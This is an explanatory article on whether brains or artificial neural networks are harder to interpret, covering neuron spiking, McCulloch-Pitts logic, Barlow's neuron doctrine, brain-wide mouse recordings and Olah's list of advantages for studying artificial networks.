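# Whether brains or artificial neural networks are harder to interpret

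## Spikes, artificial units and what it means to interpret them

Brains and artificial neural networks are both large collections of simple-looking units that pass signals to one another. In a brain, the units are nerve cells, or neurons, and most of them signal with brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. In an artificial network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, each unit is a short arithmetical formula and its signal is a number. Artificial networks took their name and first designs from biological ones, though most engineers no longer try to copy the brain closely.

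Nobody can yet fully explain how the units of a brain or an artificial neural network produce its behaviour. The problem has long been familiar in brains, but it surprises many people in artificial networks, because engineers build them and can inspect every number inside. Whether one is harder to explain depends partly on how the units work and partly on what counts as an explanation.

### How a nerve cell fires

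A typical nerve cell has a cell body, a tree of branching fibres (the dendrites) where most of its input arrives, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries its output to other cells through junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the sending cell usually releases a chemical into the synapse, which slightly changes the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane. This change makes the receiving cell more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory.

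A single voltage change rarely triggers a spike by itself. Magee (2000), in *Dendritic Integration of Excitatory Synaptic Input*, describes the usual arrangement in the mammalian central nervous system, where thousands of inputs are scattered over a cell's dendrites and the spike starts in one small region near the base of the axon. The voltage changes spread to that region and add up there, across space when synapses on different branches are active at once, and across time when one input arrives before the last has died away.

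At rest, the inside of a cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, and many cells fire once the voltage rises to around −55. Hutchins, Aune and Jessop work through an example with this 15-millivolt gap in *Introduction to Neuroscience*. Sixteen inputs of 1 millivolt each set off a spike if they all arrive together. If they arrive a millisecond apart, each has partly faded before the next one comes, so the cell will probably not fire. The cell combines all its inputs into one output, the spikes in its axon. Macmillan's *The postsynaptic neuron sums excitatory and inhibitory input* treats this combining of a thousand or more signals into one as the main way the nervous system integrates information.

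Physiologists call the spike all-or-none because of what happens at threshold. The membrane at the base of the axon holds many sodium channels that open when the voltage rises. Sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Other currents damp this loop below threshold, but above it the loop overcomes them and produces a pulse of about 100 millivolts. DePaul University's *Key Concepts* gives this figure and notes that the pulse's size does not depend on the size of the stimulus. The stimulus only triggers the pulse, whose energy comes from differences in ion concentration that the cell has already built up. A stimulus that barely reaches threshold therefore gives the same spike as one that far exceeds it, and a stimulus that falls short gives none. For a moment afterwards the fibre cannot fire again, which keeps successive spikes separate.

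Physiologists suspected this well before they could observe it directly. Adrian (1932), *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, a Nobel lecture by the British physiologist Edgar Adrian, recounts the history. Francis Gotch noticed that the electrical wave in a nerve lasts equally long after a weak shock and a strong one, and guessed that a strong shock merely activates more fibres. Keith Lucas then stimulated a strip of muscle that contained only a few fibres. As the shock grew, the contraction grew in sudden steps, and there were never more steps than fibres. Direct evidence from single nerve fibres came only after the valve amplifier became available. Adrian and his colleague Yngve Zotterman trimmed a frog's muscle until one sense organ remained, stretched the muscle, and used the amplifier to record the impulses travelling up the organ's single nerve fibre.

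Recordings of this kind show spikes of constant size and duration. In a nerve fibre from a muscle's stretch sensor, they begin at about 10 a second and rise to 50 a second or more as the stretch increases. The number of spikes per second, called the firing rate, therefore reflects the strength of the stretch. Researchers still dispute how much of the brain's computation depends on firing rates, how much on the exact timing of spikes, and how much on processing within the dendrites.

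### The artificial unit

An artificial unit keeps the adding-up and drops most of the rest. It takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and y is the output, which researchers call the unit's activation. A positive weight acts roughly like an excitatory synapse, and a negative weight like an inhibitory one. The bias shifts the point at which the unit becomes active, much as a threshold does.

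Suppose a unit has inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, weights 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 1.5, its negative weight lowers the sum to −0.5, and the output is 0. If instead the first input rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the output rises to 0.78.

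That last change has no counterpart in a single spike, whose height does not increase when the input grows. If f were a step function, giving 1 for any sum above zero and 0 otherwise, the unit would be all-or-none too, as some of the earliest artificial units were. Modern networks mostly use functions with a continuous output, in part because the standard training method relies on how the result changes when a weight changes slightly, and with a step function the result almost always stays the same. The output number therefore resembles a firing rate more than a spike.

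A network consists of many such units, usually arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights and biases, and a large language model (a network trained to predict and produce text) has billions of them. Engineers choose the network's layout, a set of examples and a measure of error, but they don't set the weights and biases by hand. The weights start out random. Backpropagation then calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

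Suppose the unit above should have output 1.0 instead of 0.7. If the error is the squared difference and the step size is 0.05, each weight changes by 0.03 times its input. The weights go from 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 to 0.83, −1.185 and 0.36, the bias becomes −0.07, and the same inputs now give about 0.89. Training consists of a vast number of these adjustments, each made to all the weights at once and averaged over many examples.

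A programmer who writes a routine for sorting names can say what each line is for, but nobody had a reason for choosing a value such as 0.83 in a trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares the weights to a compiled program, the string of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. He compares the study of networks to reverse engineering, an analogy that has shaped much of the research. The analogy is a little generous, because most compiled programs come from a readable version that somebody wrote, and no such version exists for a network's weights.

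### Two sources of opacity

People may fail to understand a system because they lack data about it or because they cannot make sense of the data they have. People often conflate these two problems when they talk about "black boxes", but either can occur without the other.

Missing data was the only obstacle to understanding the signals Adrian studied, at least at the level of the single nerve fibre. Before the amplifier, physiologists disagreed about how fast impulses followed one another in a fibre. Some inferred a very high frequency from recordings of contracting muscle and others a lower one. They could not settle the question because the voltages were a few millionths of a volt and lasted a few thousandths of a second. Once instruments could detect them, the signals turned out, in Adrian's words, "to be extremely simple".

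With a language model, by contrast, anyone who has the files can read every weight exactly and record every activation for any input. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) nonetheless concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. More recording would not help much, because every step from input to output can already be recorded. People still lack a way to compress billions of numbers into an account that a person can follow.

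A vast amount of data about the human brain is still missing. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 10¹⁵ synapses, and according to *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?*, no current imaging method comes near the resolution needed to observe exactly what is happening in a living one. Recordings from small animals are more complete. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that researchers could already record almost all the individual cells of a roundworm or a zebrafish, and up to a million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at once.

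Much of the disagreement is about a separate question, which is how complex the brain would look if we had all the data. If brains are harder to interpret only because nobody can record them properly, better instruments could reverse that, as the amplifier did for the nerve fibre. But a perfect recording wouldn't make them any easier if the difficulty is that their computation is more complex. Anyone who thinks artificial networks are harder must mean that their computations are more complex, because their data is much easier to get.

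### What counts as interpreting

The word "interpretable" is also ambiguous. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) point out in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that the fields of artificial intelligence and neuroscience apply it to artificial networks in different senses.

When AI researchers call a network interpretable, they mean that they can explain how its components contribute to its output, such as which units led an image classifier to answer "dog" and what each added. Barez and colleagues similarly define interpreting a model as finding out what it has learned and what makes it behave in a given way, which takes more than watching its outputs. Neuroscientists often have a different purpose, which is to use the network as a model of some part of the brain. For that purpose, its components need to correspond to things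 that neuroscientists can name and test, such as a brain area, recurrence (signals that loop back within a circuit), or feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. A component that corresponds to nothing of this kind is uninterpretable to a neuroscientist, even if an engineer understands it well.

A network can be interpretable in one of these senses but not the other. An engineer might work out exactly what one layer of a vision network contributes to the final answer, even though that layer corresponds to no known stage of the visual system. Or a layer's activations might closely track the firing of cells in some visual area, although nobody can say what either the layer or the cells compute. The neuroscientist would then have a usable model of the area, but the engineer still wouldn't know why the network labeled an image "dog". Kar and colleagues therefore think that the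 two fields can pursue their aims in parallel and independently. They also think that what counts as interpretable in the neuroscientific sense depends on the experiment. For example, a model of brain-scanner signals doesn't need parts that correspond to single neurons, because each signal pools the activity of many cells.

The two senses of interpretation are easy to confuse because both fields use many of the same tools. Both can search for the input that most strongly activates a given component. Both also train simple classifiers to read some property, such as the category of an object, from a pattern of activity. AI researchers call such a classifier a linear probe, and *Understanding Large Language Models* describes it as essentially equivalent to a method that neuroscientists already used on brain scans. A result from either technique can help explain an output or help match a model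 to a brain, but matching a model to a brain does not amount to explaining an output.

Only the AI researchers' sense of interpretability works for comparing brains with artificial networks. The neuroscientific sense concerns how well a model fits the brain, and it makes little sense to ask how well the brain fits itself. The AI researchers' sense applies to both systems, since we can ask how far people can explain, in terms they understand, what each system's parts compute and how that produces its behaviour. The question is which system is harder to explain in this way.

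One view is that brains should be easier to interpret because a spike either happens or does not. Another reason, according to the LessWrong post *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, is that the energy needed for long or widespread computations favours keeping them concentrated. Others hold that artificial networks are easier because researchers can record every unit, read every weight and return to exactly the same network repeatedly. Olah (2021), who studies such networks for a living, lists these advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. A third view is that both are hard because the available methods struggle with any system of very many interacting parts. The Transmitter's *Trading places* makes this case about the search for circuits, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) support it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* by tracing the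 same gaps between observation and explanation through the history of both fields.

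## The view that brains should be easier to interpret

Some people hold this view because neurons fire in all-or-none spikes, some because they think single cells stand for recognisable things, and some because of the brain's large-scale layout. These arguments are independent of one another, and at least one person accepts the argument from layout but rejects the one from spikes.

### Nerve cells as true-or-false statements

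The argument from spikes builds on McCulloch and Pitts (1943), *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Because spikes are all-or-none, the statement "cell C is firing" is either true or false at any moment, depending on which other cells fired just before. McCulloch and Pitts could therefore describe a whole net of cells in the notation of logic, using "and", "or" and "not" to represent how the cells connect.

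To make this exact, they also assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time, regardless of the cell's earlier activity or where on the cell the synapses are. They assumed that the only delay that matters is at the synapse, which lets time advance in equal steps. They also assumed that a single active inhibitory synapse blocks firing and that the wiring never changes.

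Suppose that cell A excites cell C strongly enough to fire it alone, and that cell B inhibits C. Then C computes "A and not B":

C(t) = A(t − 1) AND NOT B(t − 1)

| A fires at one step | B fires at that step | C fires at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

If C and another cell, E, can each make a cell D fire on their own, then D fires one step after either of them does. Substituting the formula for C gives D(t) = [A(t − 2) AND NOT B(t − 2)] OR E(t − 1). McCulloch and Pitts proved that this substitution always works in a net without loops, so the firing of any cell reduces to a formula about the sensory inputs. They also proved the converse, that for any formula of this kind there is a net that behaves as it describes, provided the formula is false when all the inputs are silent.

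Their own example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there longer feels only cold. If W means that the warmth receptor fires and K that the cold receptor fires, their net obeys two formulas:

Heat(t) = W(t − 1) OR [K(t − 3) AND NOT K(t − 2)]

Cold(t) = K(t − 2) AND K(t − 1)

If the cold receptor fires at step 1 only, the heat cell fires at step 4 and the cold cell never fires. If the receptor fires at steps 1 and 2, the cold cell fires at step 3. McCulloch and Pitts do not mention that the heat cell fires three steps after the cold receptor's last spike however long the cold lasted, so this net would produce a flash of heat every time a cold object left the skin. A reader can work this out from two lines of logic. If brains were like this throughout, they would be very easy to interpret.

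### From binary cells to readable brains

McCulloch and Pitts came closest to saying that brains are easy to interpret when they wrote that a specification of the net would contribute everything psychology could hope to achieve. They could not have compared brains with today's trained networks. The idea that binary cells make brains easy to interpret is an informal inference that needs several premises their theorems don't supply.

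One assumption behind this view is that nothing matters except which cells fire at which step. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real cells are more complicated. They thought that a cell's threshold shifts continuously with its chemistry and that learning changes the net permanently. To handle both, they replaced the real net with a fictitious one that had fixed connections and behaved the same way, but they warned that this equivalence was not "a factual explanation". The mathematician John von Neumann later doubted that the neuron was a digital device.

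The formulas would also have to stay short. Real brains are full of loops, and McCulloch and Pitts found nets with loops much harder to analyze than nets without them, because activity can circulate indefinitely and a cell's firing may then depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago. The number of joint states also grows quickly, from about a million for 20 binary cells to more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

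Most importantly, the statement attached to each cell would have to be about something people recognise. McCulloch and Pitts took a cell's firing to mean that its adequate stimulus had occurred, but the adequate stimulus of a cell with a thousand inputs might be a long list of patterns with nothing obvious in common. If so, the formula would explain very little even though it was exact.

Artificial networks can be binary too. A computer stores each activation of an artificial network as a string of binary digits, often sixteen of them, but this doesn't make the network easier to interpret. An engineer could also build a network entirely from step-function units, and its weights would be just as obscure. The all-or-none spike does limit how much a cell can signal in one instant. But a cell that can fire or stay silent at each of sixteen successive steps has 65,536 possible patterns, as many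 as a sixteen-digit binary activation. The all-or-none law doesn't determine whether the brain uses those patterns or only the number of spikes.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who studied vision, proposed something that would supply the missing premise about meaning. His 1972 article *Single Units and Sensation* put forward five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces:

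- To understand nervous function, one should look at how cells interact, and not at any larger or smaller scale.
- The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
- Each sensory cell has a "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, and both development and experience match these features to patterns that recur in the world.
- A perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level cells out of a very large number, each standing for an event about as complex as the meaning of a word.
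- When such a cell fires fast, it is highly certain that its trigger feature is present.

If Barlow's proposal about words is right, a person could write down what each high-level cell's activity means. The list would also be short, because few cells are active at once. If ten cells out of a thousand were active, a reader who knew each cell's trigger feature would need only ten words to describe the state of the whole group, even though the group could take more than 10²³ such states.

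He had evidence for parts of this. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* recalls that he presented many examples of cells that reacted selectively to a key pattern and kept doing so when other conditions changed. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), physiologists had found that cells respond only to particular inputs, that cells with similar preferences cluster together, and that preferences become more specialised at later stages of the visual pathway. Since some cells responded to edges and junctions, it seemed a small step to suppose that others responded to tables and perhaps to individual people.

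The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", a cell that fires only for one's grandmother. Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, invented the term in 1969 to make fun of the idea. Barlow's doctrine is milder, with a small set of cells for each perception. Either kind of code should make a brain easier to interpret. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, defines such a code as one in which each unit codes for one familiar thing and people can interpret the output of a single unit.

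Barlow's last dogma fits poorly with the argument from spikes. For McCulloch and Pitts, a cell's firing at each step indicates simply that a proposition is true. For Barlow, the firing rate indicates a degree of certainty, so a reader needs to know how fast the cell is firing as well as whether it fires. His cells are readable because of what they stand for, and they would still be readable if their output were a continuous number. An artificial unit with a clear trigger feature would therefore satisfy most of the doctrine. The doctrine favours brains only if brain cells have clear trigger features more often than artificial units do, and Barlow did not make that comparison.

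David Marr, who worked on the theory of vision, objected to the doctrine even as an account of brains. Barlow had also stated his first dogma more boldly, claiming that a description of how a single cell responds to and influences other cells was "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do. But according to Information Philosopher, he thought the dogma left out the computational theory, an account of what problem the system is solving. A physiologist might know that a cell fires for edges at a certain angle and still not know why a visual system needs to find edges, or what it does with them next.

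Marr also thought that progress had stalled. In a passage that Barwich quotes, he wrote that the 1970s had brought no discoveries as dramatic as those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that nobody had recorded new and clear high-level correlates of perception. The idea of grandmother cells persisted partly because vision researchers who doubted it, also quoted by Barwich, had "no good alternative to offer". Later work found cells that respond to a particular well-known person, but also cells whose responses drift over time.

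### Reading brains with the tools of the 1960s

Quintin Pope, who works on the interpretability of machine-learning systems, argued for this view in 2021 by pointing to what neuroscientists had achieved. Pope asks readers to imagine that aliens have given researchers a collection of AI agents, built from something like neural networks, with abilities ranging from a rat's to a person's. Each agent runs all the time, so the researchers can't copy it, pause it or rerun it on a different input. They can put at most ten electrodes into its hardware, and each electrode can detect or influence only an average over many circuits. They have only the technology and statistics of the 1960s. Anyone who knows how hard artificial networks are to interpret would probably expect these researchers to make no progress.

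Neuroscientists worked under much the same conditions and still made progress. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain rewarded the rat and changed its behaviour. Robert Heath reported similar results in people in 1963, and Pope adds that the effect appears in every vertebrate tested. Pope concludes that brains must be much more interpretable than current artificial networks, and that engineers should be able to make networks even more interpretable than brains, because evolution did not select brains for being easy to interpret.

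Pope suggests several reasons why brains might have this advantage:

- **Dropout.** Engineers often switch off a random share of a network's units at each step of training, a technique called dropout. If the share is 10%, a concept that lives in one unit disappears a tenth of the time. With three units, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so training pushes the network to spread each concept out.
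- **Sparse connections.** An artificial unit usually receives input from every unit in the layer below, so it can assemble "tree" from traces scattered across many of them. A brain cell connects to only a tiny fraction of other cells. Pope thinks this forces the brain to keep "tree" in fewer places.
- **Regional specialisation.** Researchers who know roughly what a region does have a head start in working out what its cells do.
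- **More elaborate cells.** A single brain cell may be able to represent a concept that would take several artificial units.

The point about elaborate cells conflicts with the argument from spikes, which depends on cells being simple. The dropout explanation has held up less well than the others, because developers have since trained some large language models without dropout and those models are still hard to interpret.

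Pope also considers explanations that give brains no special advantage. Larger networks of any kind may be easier to interpret, far more effort has gone into neuroscience, and publication bias and overselling probably make its results look better than they are. Pope thinks bias and overselling are likely part of the explanation but doubts that they are all of it.

A bigger difficulty is that Pope uses a broad definition of "interpretable", which includes being able to change a system's internal states to influence its behaviour predictably. Olds and Milner could do that, but they could not say what the cells under the electrode computed, which interpretation in the narrower sense requires. One reader made a similar point in reply, distinguishing useful clues about what a system is doing from a complete understanding of it. Pope answered that these lie on one spectrum, with better explanations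 covering more of the factors that determine behaviour. That seems fair, but it places brain stimulation near the lower end.

The comparison is also slightly uneven. An animal that learns from rewards needs something in its brain to register them. A language model's training program is usually separate from the network, so the finished network need not contain a reward centre. Olds and Milner may have found one in the brain more because learning from rewards requires something like it than because brains are easy to interpret.

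### Fixed modules and limited rewiring

In another online discussion, a commenter who had spent years studying the brain argued that brains should be easier to interpret, but only at the level of the whole system, because they consist of modules that mostly do the same jobs in the same places in different people, and even in different species. The commenter's example was the substantia nigra, a small structure in the midbrain, which they described as performing one critical, hardwired task. They conceded that brain cells and their connections are harder to work with than the weights of an artificial network, and said they were not claiming that spiking networks are more interpretable.

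These modules also stay in the same place. The brain lays down its long-range wiring before birth, largely under genetic control, and afterwards a cell can shift its connections only a short distance. When people recover from a stroke, it is mainly because tissue at the edge of the damage takes over some of the lost work. The commenter gave the example of a person trying to hide fear from a scientist who has electrodes in the relevant part of the brain. With practice the person might learn to feel less fear, but could not move the same fear to another part of the brain. Another participant noted that artificial networks don't have this constraint. A function can be anywhere in the network, in several places at once or across several layers, and it may be somewhere else after retraining.

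Others in the discussion objected. One pointed out that an artificial network's connections are also fixed, and that training can make the network do enormously varied things by changing only their strengths. Fixed wiring alone therefore doesn't show that functions stay in one place. Another suggested that cleverer animals have more undifferentiated brain tissue, such as the cerebral cortex, so modularity might be a feature of the older and simpler parts of the brain. The original commenter replied that people greatly overestimate how interchangeable parts of the cortex are.

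### What a brain-wide recording found

Until recently, nobody could check how neatly a whole mammalian brain divides its work among regions, because each laboratory recorded a few regions during its own task. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025), twelve laboratories working together as the International Brain Laboratory used 699 fine electrode probes to record from 279 brain areas in 139 mice performing the same task. The probes picked up 621,733 units, many of which mix the signals of several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these from 201 regions.

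In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to move the pattern to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The pattern varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. The mouse then had to guess the side based on where the pattern had appeared more often in recent trials. The mice chose correctly about 81% of the time.

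Angelaki and colleagues then looked for signals of the pattern's side in the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared, of the mouse's choice in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, and of success or failure in the 200 milliseconds after the outcome. They used several methods, three of which gave a count of regions with a significant signal, out of 201:

| Method | Side of the pattern | Choice | Outcome |
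|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the variable from a region's joint activity | 40 | 172 | 198 |
| Testing single cells, with the other variables held constant | 19 | 120 | 193 |
| Comparing the paths of population activity over time | 104 | 115 | 200 |

By every method, more than half of the regions carried a signal of the coming choice. These signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in many cortical areas. Angelaki and colleagues conclude that the data rule out any model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. The International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) presents the result as a challenge to the traditional view that the brain processes information in a hierarchy.

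This makes it harder to interpret a brain one module at a time. If decisions formed in one place, a researcher could study that place and ignore most of the rest. A decision signal in a region doesn't show that the region helps to make the decision, and Angelaki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the different systems make distinct contributions. Earlier experiments found that silencing a region with decision signals sometimes makes little difference to behaviour. Outcome signals are even harder to interpret, because a mouse starts licking when it gets a water reward, and much of the activity may reflect the licking.

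Defenders of modularity can point to the other columns of the same table. When the researchers tested single cells, only 0.5% responded to the pattern's side, compared with 4% for the choice. Signals of the side also reached regions in order, arriving in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds, in the primary visual cortex after about 42, and in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 or more. The signal was brief in the visual areas but built up gradually in the later regions, as one would expect of a decision in progress. Regions therefore differ in what they carry and when, but how sharply they differ depends on the method. The comparison of population paths found the pattern's side in 104 regions, nearly as many as for choice.

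The map also gives some support to the claim that modules stay in the same places. Angelaki and colleagues assigned every cell to a region in a standard atlas and combined the results from different mice. This would have blurred the map if the areas that handled vision in one mouse handled movement in another. The recordings don't test the claim about rewiring, because the mice had finished their training and nobody disturbed their brains to see whether functions would move to other areas.

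One part of the commenter's example, the reticular part of the substantia nigra, was among the 201 regions. Its activity predicted both the pattern's side and the mouse's choice. The signal for the pattern's side may be a by-product of the choice signal, because the two are hard to separate when a mouse usually answers correctly. Most of the regions rich in choice-related cells also showed no visual response in the single-cell tests. The choice signal did hold up in those tests, and it fits the usual view that the structure helps to select movements. But 119 other regions passed the same test for a choice signal, so the result doesn't show what the substantia nigra adds to the decision.

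## The view that artificial networks are easier to interpret

Researchers can find out what one unit adds to an artificial network's answer by setting its output to zero and running the network again, whereas they would have to interfere with the substantia nigra in living mice to find out what it adds to a mouse's decision. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a 2021 note by Olah, lists six such advantages of studying artificial networks. Olah wrote that he knew little about neuroscience but was sometimes struck by how much easier his own job was. His main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Neuroscientists have narrowed some of the gaps since then.

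### Recording every unit

Olah says it is not unusual to record how every unit in an artificial network responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and the units don't tire. A researcher who forgets to test something can return to the same unchanged units the next day.

Neuroscientists have to trade the number of cells they record against precision. Dense electrode probes now record several thousand neurons at once, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow when calcium enters an active cell, can record a million neurons in mice but generally blurs individual spikes together. Voltage imaging can separate the spikes, but only in tens of thousands of cells. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

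Large recordings from freely moving animals are even rarer. In *CortexCAM*, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) combined four miniature microscopes to image more than 9,000 neurons across the cortex of mice that could walk around.

Cells in the cortex are also noisy. The same picture produces a somewhat different number of spikes each time, so to estimate a cell's underlying firing rate, experimenters must either show the picture repeatedly or use a statistical model. Repetition takes recording time that could have gone to new pictures.

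### Weights as well as wiring

Olah pointed out that even a complete connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, would leave out the weights. Neuroscientists still wouldn't know which connections are excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong each one is. The file that stores an artificial network contains all of this. Since researchers also know the formula for each unit, they can sometimes work out an algorithm just by reading the weights.

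Connectomes have improved greatly since 2021. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* maps a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which has 166,691 neurons. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image it, and people then spent an estimated 44 person-years correcting the automatic tracing. The researchers also predicted which chemicals the cells release, which often indicates whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

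A brain's wiring diagram does not show the strength of each connection. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, warn that the number of synapses between two cells does not translate directly into a functional weight. The diagram also leaves out how excitable each cell is and how chemical signals from elsewhere change its behaviour.

### Shared weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. A unit that detects a curve in the top left corner has identical copies for all the other positions, and anyone who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimated that this sharing of weights reduces the number of distinct units in the early stages of such networks by a factor of 10,000 or more. He counted only about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough for people to study one at a time, compared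 with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

Part of the fly's brain repeats in a similar way. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons in the pathways that detect motion, where a small circuit recurs in hundreds of columns across the visual field. They assumed that all cells of one type have the same properties, and that for any two types, the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses. These assumptions reduced the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734.

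They then trained 50 versions of the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from real neurons. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or to dimming for all 32 cell types for which experiments had established the answer. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from a circuit's wiring when they also know what the circuit is for, as they did here after decades of work on fly vision. But the 50 versions performed about equally well with different values for the unknown numbers, so researchers cannot learn the true strengths from the model. The repetition in the fly is also only approximate, unlike the exact copies in a convolutional network.

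### Inputs made to order

A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a dog's head, an ear, a patch of fur, or something that often appears near dogs. Researchers can find out which by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. Anything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so if the image shows only an eye, the unit probably detects eyes. The method usually needs extra constraints to produce a recognisable image, and Olah cautions that these affect how to read the result.

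Nobody can calculate how a living cell's firing would change with each pixel. Neuroscientists have therefore trained artificial networks to predict a cell's firing, then optimised images for the artificial stand-in. Olah worried that such an image might contain things that excite the stand-in but aren't needed to excite the real cell. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses such stand-ins, known as digital twins, to test more than a million images per neuron. The first limitation it lists is that the responses are predicted, not measured, though earlier experiments in living animals had confirmed that images made with digital twins excite the intended cells.

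Another approach uses real neurons instead of the stand-in to guide the search. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers implanted electrodes in the visual areas of macaque monkeys. An image-generating network produced a batch of pictures, and the researchers showed each one for a tenth of a second and scored it by the neuron's firing rate. An algorithm then used the scores to choose the next batch.

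Scoring pictures by the real cell's response avoids Olah's objection. But the generator limits which pictures can appear, so some features of the final picture may come from the generator and not from the cell's preferences. The search is also slow. With pauses between pictures, the monkey sees at most four a second, so a million would take almost three days of uninterrupted viewing.

### Switching units off and editing them

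Researchers can switch off any unit in an artificial network, set it to any value, or change a single weight. Olah gives several examples. Bau and colleagues removed trees or windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off certain units. Hilton and colleagues made an artificial agent blind to one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact. Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced their version into the original.

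The closest biological method is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter cells so that light can activate or silence them. Newer equipment shapes laser light to target individual cells. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a new microscope for testing how distant brain areas influence each other. According to the paper, targeting individual cells had been possible only within patches of one or two square millimetres, which are too small for such tests.

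The light used to stimulate neurons can also activate neighbouring cells by accident. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* describes a way to reduce this problem by measuring how each neuron reacts to light aimed close to it, then choosing better targets. Neuroscientists still have no general way to set a chosen synapse to a chosen strength, whereas researchers can set a weight in an artificial network by changing one number in a file.

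### Many researchers, one network

Olah and his collaborators know that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars. Anyone with a copy of the network can check this and build on it, and thousands of such units serve as "footholds" for further work. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses it, because electrodes have to come out, animals die and cells change.

Public datasets now offer a partial substitute. One, MICrONS, covers several areas of a mouse's visual cortex, and *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the tools for exploring it. As *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* notes, the dataset combines the responses of more than 75,000 neurons to natural videos with the wiring of the same cells. Many groups can use it to study the same piece of brain, but they can't show the mouse another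 video, because the wiring could be mapped only after the mouse died.

Flies come closer to offering a usable starting point for interpretation, because researchers can recognise the same type of cell in different individuals. Kyllmann and Keesey give the example of LT52, a type of visual neuron that nobody had described before it appeared in a connectome. Researchers traced its inputs back to sensors in the foreleg and its outputs to cells that help the fly steer. They also used the connectome to find genetic strains that let them target LT52 and record from it in living flies. They concluded that it probably stops a fly from steering towards its own leg while grooming. Another laboratory can now look for the same type of cell in its own flies, though not the identical cell.

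Olah adds that another advantage of his research is that he doesn't have to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering. But he thinks it's worth asking whether artificial networks might someday deserve moral consideration too.

### Simple operations on large matrices

Olah's list mostly covers what researchers can do to a network. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes the stronger claim that artificial networks may be about as readable as an intelligent system can be. The title refers to a common complaint that modern AI consists of huge matrices of numbers that nobody can read, and that developers should therefore build it from something else.

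The post argues that there is probably nothing better to build general intelligence from than many simple, connected units. Every generally intelligent system we know of, including every clever animal, is built this way. Today's artificial networks are the easiest of these systems to follow because their operations happen in step. In a network of spiking cells, each cell fires at its own moment, so a researcher has to track when things happen as well as what happens. If the weights were physical properties of a device or a piece of tissue, reading even one could take a lot of work. The commenter who defended brains for their fixed modules was replying to this post.

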